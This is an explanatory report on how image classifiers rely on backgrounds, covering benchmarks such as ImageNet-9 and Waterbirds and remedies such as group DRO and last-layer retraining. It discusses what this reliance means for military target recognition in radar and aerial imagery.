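# Background reliance in image recognition and what it means for military target recognition

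## What is background reliance, and why would it matter for recognising military vehicles?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as cow, sheep or lorry. Background reliance is a classifier's use of image content outside the object to decide what the object is. For example, a classifier that labels a cow correctly in a meadow but wrongly on a beach is relying partly on the meadow. Researchers have studied the effect mainly in everyday photographs, where mistakes do little harm. Armed forces also use image classifiers to identify vehicles in pictures from aircraft, drones and satellites, where a wrong label can contribute to a strike on the wrong people.

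### What training rewards

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable settings. To build one, researchers collect images, attach the correct label to each, and usually split the collection at random. The larger part, the training set, serves to adjust the settings. The rest, the test set, stays aside until the end and gives an estimate of how the finished model does on pictures it has not met. For n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the training program looks for settings that make the average error as small as possible:

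average error = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the network and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the network's answer moves away from the label. Standard training minimises this sum, which is known as empirical risk minimisation. The formula doesn't take into account which part of the image produced the answer, so if grass reliably appears with the label "cow", the network can lower the sum just as well by using the grass as by using the horns.

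*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy example, a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when position no longer matched the label. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A person would go by shape, but nothing in the training data indicates that shape is the right rule, and a test set with the same layout cannot distinguish between the three.

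Position, in this example, is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task's designer wants to test. It was exposed by a distribution shift, which is a difference between the images a model learned from and those it is used on. Randomly splitting one collection into training and test images creates no such shift, so a classifier can score very well on the test and then fail in use. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

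The choice of network can rule out some shortcuts. A convolutional network, a common design for image work, slides the same small filters across the whole picture, so it could not have learned the star-and-moon position rule. But this design does not similarly prevent the network from relying on grass in the background.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives several reasons why a network might use the background even when the object is in plain view. Sometimes the background is easier to learn. Sometimes the object varies more from picture to picture than its surroundings do, so the background is the more consistent guide within that data. Large networks can also memorise exceptions. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 training images show tanks on grass or lorries on tarmac, and 50 show the reverse. A rule that grass means tank and tarmac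 means lorry gets 950 right, and a big enough network can memorise the other 50 without learning what a tank looks like.

### Context and accident

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a cue and a label that may not hold in other data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes two sources of such links. Some exist in the world, such as the link between waterbirds and water, where they spend more time than landbirds do. Others come from the way people gathered the data, as when every waterbird picture carries one photographer's signature. Both kinds are spurious if the task is to recognise the bird by its own features, however strong the link. Whether a cue is relevant depends on the task, so if someone wanted to sort birds by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the plumage would be a distraction.

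When an object and its background go together in the real world, the link is often worth using. Ships are on water, and an analyst who sees a long grey shape in a harbour is right to think of a ship first. People also recognise objects faster in their usual settings, though Geirhos and colleagues note that removing the setting harms human recognition much less than a network's. Some cases are borderline. Dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, and one skin-cancer classifier reportedly became more likely to call a lesion malignant when the image contained a ruler. That could be a defect, or a fair use of the doctor's suspicion, which would keep working in any clinic where doctors have the same habit.

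However, useful context fails when an object appears somewhere unusual, such as a ship in dry dock, and these cases are too rare to lower an average score much. Military vehicles raise a further problem that photograph collections do not, because a vehicle's owner chooses where to put it and may well prefer a place where nobody expects it. The usual setting also changes when a war moves from farmland to a city, or from summer to winter.

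Accidental links between a vehicle and its background are less useful. If a survey team recorded one vehicle type in one field on one damp morning, the field's appearance would predict the vehicle perfectly within the data but would not help identify it anywhere else. People viewing the images may not notice such a link, particularly if the images do not resemble photographs.

### Target recognition and its images

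Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that identifies military objects in sensor data. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists its purposes as better intelligence, less harm to civilians and friendly forces, and eventually support for autonomous platforms. The technology is already in service. The US military's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times reported. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. These figures do not show how much of the error came from backgrounds.

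ATR works mostly with three types of image. Visible-light cameras are cheap and compact and emit nothing that would give away their position, but they need daylight. Infrared cameras also emit nothing, and because they record heat, they work at night too. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses and builds an image of the ground from echoes gathered along a flight path. It has a long range and works in the dark and in any weather. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) point out in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* that visible-band sensors cannot work in those conditions. However, SAR equipment is bulkier and more expensive, and an enemy can detect its signal.

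A radar image has no colour, and it shows a vehicle as a cluster of bright points rather than a complete outline. The full image may cover a square kilometre or more. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross describe the usual routine in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*. A first program scans the scene and cuts out small patches that might hold a target, and a second program examines only those patches. A patch cut out around one target is called a chip.

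Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divide a chip into three regions:

- The target is the vehicle itself, usually bright and central.
- The radar shadow is a dark area behind the vehicle, where the vehicle blocked the beam.
- Clutter is everything else, meaning echoes from the ground and vegetation.

The shadow makes "background" harder to define in radar images than in photographs. It lies outside the vehicle, but the vehicle's shape produces it, so a classifier that uses it may be using good evidence. Clutter doesn't provide such evidence, because the vehicle doesn't produce it. It can differ from one chip to the next even where the ground looks like nothing but flat grass, because the height, density and moisture of the plants all affect the echo.

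One of the two most important datasets for this report is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public American set of SAR image chips showing ten types of military vehicle. A radar aircraft recorded them over grassland in Alabama in 1995 and Florida in 1996. In the standard test, networks are trained on chips taken with the radar angled 17 degrees downward, then tested on the same vehicle types at 15 degrees. They now reach about 99% accuracy.

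*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset of the same name as a successor. It covers 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes: city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil. The advertised total is 194,324 images, but *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) notes that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, and uses the 97,375 separate image chips in the public release. The box around the vehicle takes up only about an eighth of the area of a typical chip.

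### The tank story

The most famous example of background reliance is a military story that is probably untrue. In the common version, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each, and found that it sorted the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tried its own photographs and got results no better than chance. Someone eventually noticed that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the trees alone on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks.

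*Detecting Tanks* (2015), a blogger's attempt to find the source of the story, traced it back only as far as a 1992 paper by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend" and cited no source. Hubert Dreyfus retold it in nearly the same words in a book from the same year, but without calling it a legend. In the book, the tanks are in sunshine and the empty woods are under cloud, the reverse of the common version.

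*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reports a longer search and gathers many more versions of the story, which differ in nearly every detail. The story is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the 1991 Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, told a version in which the weather plays no part and the giveaway is a difference in brightness between two rolls of film, caused by how they were developed.

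Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did publish research in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, but neither their paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention a failure. Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A related report from 1962 describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, which would have made it hard for the system to learn to recognise sunshine. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that he had attended a talk on tank detection in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, and had suggested from the audience that the network had merely separated a bright picture from a dim one. No one is known to have checked whether he was right. His objection may have turned into an anecdote as people retold it, but this is also a guess.

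A classified project may still have made this mistake. But the story can't be traced to a source and its details change between tellings, so it is sensible to treat it as a legend and not as evidence of how often networks make the mistake.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues more broadly that the story exaggerates the danger for modern systems. Today's networks usually start from training on huge photograph collections with many classes, photographers and places, and it is hard to find a shortcut that works across all of them. Engineers also vary brightness and framing at random during training. Geirhos and colleagues are less reassured, and hold that shortcuts are still plentiful in very large datasets. This disagreement matters less for military vehicles than it might seem, because the optimistic argument depends on varied training data, which target recognition tends to lack.

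The same essay includes a case with a named witness, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, that shows what happens without it. He had student workers photograph 54 classes of insect in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the pixels behind its answers showed that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

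Radar surveys can easily lead to background reliance too. A crew parks a vehicle on a patch of ground and the aircraft records it from every side. In MSTAR's standard training set, eight of the ten vehicle types are each represented by a single vehicle, with 233 to 299 image chips of each. Shaya found that a network still classified 73% of MSTAR test chips correctly with the vehicle blanked out, compared with 10% for guessing.

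A military system has also failed when conditions changed, although the cause is less clear. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, in Defense One, quotes Major General Daniel Simpson on an experimental program that first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Accuracy was about 25%, while the program's stated confidence was 90%. The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, so the episode is an example of distribution shift, but it doesn't show whether the background contributed to the failure.

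### Few images and fewer backgrounds

ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the research on backgrounds, has more than a million images in 1,000 classes. The standard MSTAR training set has 3,671 chips, all on grass. More data would help, but collecting it means flying a radar, which is expensive. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* gives this expense as the likely reason a set from the 1990s remained the standard for over twenty years. Access is also a problem, since pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians, according to the Defense One article.

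This affects the methods as much as the scores. Researchers who suspect that a photograph classifier depends on grass can find counterexample images, which break the usual pairing of object and background, and test or retrain the classifier with them. A team with images of one vehicle in one field may have no such counterexamples and no way to get them. Research on photographs has produced many tests and remedies for background reliance, but most of that work used plentiful pictures and many backgrounds, so some of its findings may not hold when there are few of either.

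## How much do photograph classifiers depend on the background?

Researchers usually measure background reliance by keeping an object and changing its background. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) did this with photographs from ImageNet, and researchers still use its test set, ImageNet-9, in 2026. Any change in accuracy comes from either the new background or damage from cutting and pasting. Much of the design serves to separate these two causes.

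### How ImageNet-9 works

ImageNet's classes are narrow, and too few images in each have a bounding box, a rectangle marking where the object is. Xiao and colleagues therefore merged 370 classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They kept only images with exactly one box, which left 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class.

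They made seven altered versions from these. Some needed only the box, and for the others they ran GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object's pixels from its surroundings. They discarded images where GrabCut failed, and they also removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.

| Version | Object | Background | Type of test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | Background-only |
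| Only-BG-T | Covered with repeated strips of the background | Unchanged | Background-only |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | Background-only |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | Target-only |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class | Background swap |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class | Background swap |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class on the list | Background swap |

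The repeated strips look crude, but they avoid a problem with software that fills a hole with plausible content. Such software may have learned that flowers often have insects on them, and could then draw an insect in the gap, restoring the evidence that the test is meant to remove.

Networks trained on all of ImageNet choose between 1,000 classes, so their outputs must be converted to the nine broader classes of ImageNet-9. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) applies ImageNet-9 to 24 ready-made networks and adds up the probabilities of all the narrow classes within each broad one.

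### The background gap

ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, was trained on ImageNet and classified 96.2% of the unaltered test images correctly, but only 76.3% of the Mixed-Rand images. Some of this 19.9-point fall may come from the pasting itself. Pasted objects have rough edges and sometimes carry traces of their old surroundings, which could cause errors even in a network that ignored backgrounds completely.

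Mixed-Same has the same flaws, because Xiao and colleagues made it with the same cut-outs and the same pasting. The difference is that its backgrounds still fit the object's class. This makes it the right baseline, and the background gap is

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

For this ResNet-50, the gap is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points, less than a third of the total fall. The other 13.9 points come from the pasting or from losing each object's original background.

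The comparison between networks depends on the baseline too. Xiao and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet-9 with about four times as many images.

| Test | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the larger ImageNet-9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered images | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
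| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The second network depends on backgrounds more than twice as much as the first, measured by the drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand. The two look almost equally dependent if the drop is measured from unaltered images instead (19.9 and 20.7 points).

The gap slightly understates the effect, since about one Mixed-Rand background in nine matches the object's class by chance. On Mixed-Next, which has no such matches, the second network's accuracy dropped further, to 71.2%. Each object appears in both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, so *Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares the two sets image by image, keeping only pairs in which the object has the same pixels and position.

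Across all the networks in the 2020 study, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the larger ImageNet-9. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Increasing the number of training images sixteenfold raised accuracy but barely changed the gap. Splitting the nine classes into 144 narrower ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3.

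Training on more pictures of the same kind improved the network but did not make it less dependent on the background. If radar classifiers behave similarly, recording more chips over the same grass would not reduce their dependence on the background either, but this is an inference from photographs.

### What a background reveals by itself

Training a network on backgrounds alone tests whether they contain enough information to predict the class. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on each of the three background-only versions. These networks classified between 42% and 49% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, although their training images contained no complete objects.

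Their scores on background-only images were mostly similar, but some of that accuracy came from traces of the object. The network trained on black silhouettes reached 71% on other silhouettes, because a silhouette shows an object's shape. Even a rectangle indicates the object's size. A network trained on objects against black could not have learned about backgrounds, but it still scored about 23% on background-only images, and one trained on Mixed-Rand scored about 15%. A background-only score a little above 11% is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on backgrounds.

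An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on whole pictures from the larger ImageNet-9 clearly used this information, scoring 43.6% on Only-BG-T. The ImageNet-trained version scored 17.8%, which is low enough that box size might account for much of it.

### Backgrounds chosen to cause errors

Xiao and colleagues tested objects on arbitrary backgrounds in Mixed-Rand, and also looked for the worst backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

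The 87.5% figure counts an object as vulnerable if any one of a large number of backgrounds leads the classifier to mislabel it, so it is not an error rate. But it is a better guide than the average when someone chooses the background on purpose, as the owner of a military vehicle can.

An opponent would not normally be able to experiment on the classifier. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether that is much of an obstacle. Li took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background, and split 40 ready-made ImageNet classifiers in half. Li used one half to find which of the 40,320 ways of assigning a different background to each kind of object was worst for the classifiers, then tested that assignment on the other half with new photographs.

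To control for the effect of pasting, Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. The 14 remaining classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy with random background assignments and 43.7% with the worst assignment. So backgrounds that are bad for some classifiers are also bad for others, though the effect is a modest 6.6 percentage points.

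Most of the drop in accuracy came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Excluding those objects and backgrounds, the remaining drop was too uncertain to count as evidence. In Li's measurements on the first half of the classifiers, the effect was so uneven that an average over classes could hide a serious weakness in one of them. Compared with plain grey, a building background lowered accuracy on aeroplanes by 51 points, while clouds lowered it by 4. For trucks, the sea lowered accuracy by 21 points, grass by 19 and sky by less than 1. No background changed accuracy on dogs by much more than 2 points.

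### Images that need their background

Xiao and colleagues also estimated how often a correct answer depends on the background. They compared the answers of a network trained on the standard ImageNet-9 images on each whole photograph with its answers on the Mixed-Rand and background-only versions. They describe about 35% of the test images as requiring their background, because the network was right about the whole photograph but wrong once the object was on a random background.

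The 35% figure probably overestimates how much classifiers depend on the background. The same network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on unaltered images to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds still fit the class, so damage from pasting objects onto new backgrounds must account for some of the 35%. The network was also fairly weak, having been trained on only about 45,000 images.

In only about 3% of images, the background caused the network to misclassify an object that it classified correctly elsewhere. Relying on the background therefore helps far more often than it hurts, as long as objects appear in their usual places.

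### Training on random backgrounds

One remedy is to train on Mixed-Rand, where the background does not predict the class. Xiao and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand test images by 17.3 points, although their full results show a rise from 53.6% to 71.5%, or 17.9 points. Accuracy on Mixed-Next rose by 22.3 points. The background gap disappeared, and accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to about 15%.

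The network trained on pictures whose backgrounds were unrelated to their class was less accurate on unaltered photographs, at 73.2% compared with 86.0% for the network trained normally. A network trained on Mixed-Same, where the background remained a good guide to the class, reached 75.0%. Training on pasted pictures therefore seems to account for about 11 points of the loss, and removing the link between background and class for less than 2.

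Cleaner cut-outs might recover some of the lost accuracy, but not the part that came from a cue that was deliberately removed. Xiao and colleagues checked cut-outs by hand only in the test set, so the training images included some bad ones.

### Whether stronger networks rely on backgrounds less

In the 2020 results, networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet generally had smaller background gaps. In the main comparison, the least accurate ImageNet-trained network (67.9%) had a gap of 13.6 points, and the most accurate (80.0%) had a gap of 7.8 points. There were exceptions, including the ResNet-50, which had the smallest gap but not the highest accuracy. More accurate networks also tended to do better on backgrounds alone.

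Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found the same combination in a separate study of 32 networks. They used 31,801 ImageNet images, leaving out those in which the object filled less than 5% or more than 70% of the picture. When they masked the object with a white patch, ResNet-18, a small network, still named the right class out of 1,000 in 0.9% of cases, and a much larger network did so in 5.9%. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

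Sehwag and colleagues' switching test kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture. Accuracy fell for every network, but less for the stronger ones. They also tried two smaller photograph collections. On VOC12, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% with white backgrounds and to 46% with textures. On Caltech101, it fell from 94% to 85% with white and to 74% with textures. These falls are not background gaps, because the test had no equivalent of Mixed-Same. Textures lowered accuracy more than white did, which suggests that the replacement background itself causes errors, in addition to those caused by the loss of context.

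A network can do better on backgrounds alone and still lose less accuracy when they change, because it can improve at extracting information from both the object and the background while giving the object more weight when both are present. A high background-only score therefore shows that a network can use the background, but a background swap is needed to measure how much the background affects its answers when an object is visible.

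Scores on Mixed-Rand have risen since 2020, when the best network in the main comparison reached 78.0%. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) lists 91.9% for a version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. Automatically cutting out the object and classifying it alone raised this to 95.2%, but only when the correct label was used to choose which cut-out was the object. Without the label, accuracy dropped to 88.6%, below the score for the whole picture.

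*LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026) reports both the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand scores needed to calculate the gap, for three mid-sized image models trained on captioned pictures. With a simple classifier fitted on top, the models scored 96–97% on unaltered images, 89–91% on Mixed-Same and 77–80% on Mixed-Rand. The gaps of 11 to 12 points are well within the 2020 range, so newer training methods have not removed the effect in models of this size.

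### From two backgrounds to a scale

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand use only matching or random backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested backgrounds between these extremes. They used ten trained classifiers to estimate how similar ImageNet's classes are to one another, then pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly dissimilar classes. They ran the resulting 953,862 pictures through 35 models.

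Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, by 9 to 19 points depending on the model and by 14.5 points on average. After Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the size and position of the objects and for the difficulty of individual cut-outs and backgrounds, the average fall was about 9.9 points, and accuracy still fell for every model. Differences in the visibility of pasted edges explained almost none of the decline.

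Natural backgrounds such as fields and forests usually made a mismatched object harder to recognise, while man-made scenes such as roads and rooms more often made it easier. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes may look more alike and so create stronger expectations, but they did not test this.

Bersch and colleagues also tested models on objects alone and backgrounds alone. Placing the object on plain black, plain white or noise lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. With the object removed, six representative models still picked the right class out of 1,000 for an average of 13.3% of images. Sehwag and colleagues found a rate of 5.9% for a very large network in 2020, but the difference doesn't show that reliance has more than doubled, because Bersch and colleagues filled the hole with generated scenery instead of a white patch. The scenery looks more natural,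 and they inspected the results by eye, but Xiao and colleagues avoided this type of software because it might restore clues about the object.

Another experiment examined how errors arise in vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into small patches and combine information from all of them. In some errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the final answer was wrong. The correct class was nearly always among the network's top five in these cases, and a rule that took the patches into account raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points. However, most of the decline came from pictures where few patches showed any sign of the object, which the rule was not designed to help with.

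### Photographs without pasting

These experiments all use edited pictures, so several groups have looked for the same effect in unedited photographs. ObjectNet, a 2019 test set, contains photographs of familiar objects against unusual backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues note that networks lose considerable accuracy on it, but the objects also appear at unfamiliar angles, so the drop can't be attributed to the background alone.

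In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a set of wildlife photographs covering 45 kinds of animal. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and compared photographs of the same animal in an easy setting and a hard one, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. The easy group has 7,174 photographs and the hard group 5,926. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 81.4% on the easy group and 66.1% on the hard one, a drop of 15.4 points. ConvNeXt-L, a newer and larger network, dropped 7.7 points.

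The groups differ in more than their backgrounds. Wang and colleagues chose each pair of settings because a version of CLIP did well on one and badly on the other, which would also pick out settings where the animals are harder to see. Rubinstein and colleagues checked this by replacing the backgrounds with grey, which should have eliminated the difference in accuracy between the groups if backgrounds fully explained it. For the version of CLIP they tested, the difference shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it seems to have other causes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) likewise warns that a fall in accuracy on CounterAnimal doesn't prove that a model relies on backgrounds.

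*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) avoids this problem by removing the object from real photographs. The researchers collected object outlines for 15 ImageNet classes with unusually strong background cues, including dog sleds, hockey pucks and snorkels. They then greyed out the object, greyed out the whole box around it, or covered the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. A small vision transformer still gave the original label more than half the time in all three cases. In many tests, adding noise to the background also hurt classification more than adding noise to the object.

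These extreme classes do not represent ImageNet as a whole, but they help show when background reliance is worst. Moayeri and colleagues found that the objects in them were smaller and further from the centre than those in a more typical set of classes. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports a similar pattern in ImageNet, with stronger background cues where objects are smaller or less central. The vehicle in a radar chip also fills little of the image, but it is usually in the middle.

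## What did Waterbirds and its successors teach about training against a background shortcut?

Researchers most often use Waterbirds to compare ways of reducing background reliance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced this benchmark, which is smaller than ImageNet-9, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. A few of its training images are counterexamples, in which the bird is on the wrong kind of background. The best-known remedies give those few images more influence, so they depend heavily on the training set containing such images.

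### Four groups of birds

To build Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of a photo collection that included an outline of every bird, then pasted them onto scenes from a second collection. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) from landbirds (all other species). The backgrounds show either water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

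A group is all the images that share one label and one background type, so there are four:

| Group | Training images |
| --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |

Suppose a model ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, which is 95%. It also gets all 240 images in the two minority groups wrong. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers report the accuracy of the group where the model does worst:

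worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (correct answers in g ÷ images in g)

The model that reads only the background scores 0% on this measure.

Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set, so that every group was large enough to measure. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on Waterbirds in the standard way. Its average accuracy was 97.3% when they weighted the groups by their share of the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. The network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had apparently memorised many of these exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

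Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained classifiers on smaller and smaller random subsets of Waterbirds. As the subsets shrank, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random tenth of the training set would contain only five or six waterbirds on land.

### Minimising the largest group loss

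In standard training, 56 images out of 4,795 barely affect the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over network settings: maximum over groups g of (average loss in g)

The training program gives every group a weight and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a group at random and draws an image from it.
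2. It computes the network's loss ℓ on that image.
3. It multiplies the group's weight by exp(η·ℓ), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the loss, taking a larger step if the group's weight is larger.

A group with high losses therefore gains weight until the network improves on it. But if the network can memorise the training set, the loss falls to almost zero in every group, and group DRO has little left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found that they had to stop the network from fitting the training images perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large parameter values or by ending training after one pass through the data.

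| Training | Standard training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until the network fits every training image | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| With a strong penalty on large settings | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The same limits had opposite effects on the two methods. A network that cannot fit every training image has to get some wrong. Standard training minimizes the average loss, so the errors concentrate in the rare groups, which contribute least to that average. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, so it cannot offset high loss on a rare group with low loss on the common ones.

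Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test performance. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant chosen by trial. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Combined with the strong penalty, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. After a wider search over training settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. Showing the network all four groups equally often was enough to reach 88.0%, so rebalancing accounted for much of the benefit.

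Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, so someone has to record the background type as well as the bird. It can still help when the labels are imperfect. In a test on celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy with these labels was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with standard training.

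### Methods that need fewer labels

Labelling the background of every image is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by training two networks. They train the first in the standard way, with limits on how closely it can fit the data. If it has learned to rely on the background, many of the training images it gets wrong will show birds on a background unusual for their type. They then train the second network, giving extra weight to all the images the first got wrong. They need background labels only for a smaller validation set, kept aside for choosing between versions of a model.

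Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that most of the network does not need retraining. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer combines them into a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues found that standard training produces features of both the object and the background, and that the fault lies mainly in how much weight the last layer gives each.

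Deep feature reweighting (DFR) first trains the whole network in the standard way. It then freezes every layer except the last and fits a new last layer on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common. The background no longer predicts the label in that set, so the new layer should give more weight to the bird. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that this second step is a logistic regression, which is much simpler than training a full network.

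DFR can only reweight features that reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important information before that layer. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

*Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists each method's score on Waterbirds and any labels it needs beyond the ordinary class labels, which every method needs.

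| Method | Group labels on training images | Group labels on validation images | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | None | None | 74.9% |
| Just Train Twice | None | For choosing settings | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | All | For choosing settings | 91.4% |
| DFR | None | For choosing settings and retraining the last layer | 92.9% |

Qiao and colleagues also list SELF, which reaches 93.0% without group labels, so these labels are not essential on Waterbirds. SELF builds a roughly balanced set from images on which the main network and an auxiliary model disagree, then retrains the last layer. All these remedies still need counterexample images in the data, labelled or not.

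### Removing the counterexamples

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) tested this dependence. They trained classifiers on the full Waterbirds training set, then on a version without the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land, which make up only 5% of the training images. The test set still contained all four groups.

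| Method | Worst group, with minority groups in training | Worst group, without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Standard training with heavy image alteration | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Method of Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Automated background swapping | 93.0% | 92.2% |

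DFR went from one of the best methods to the worst in the table. Without minority groups, a "balanced" set contains equal numbers of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the background predicts the label perfectly. Retraining the last layer on that set therefore does not favor the bird's features over the background's. Group DRO has a similar problem because each class now has only one group, so improving performance on the worst group only improves it on the worst class.

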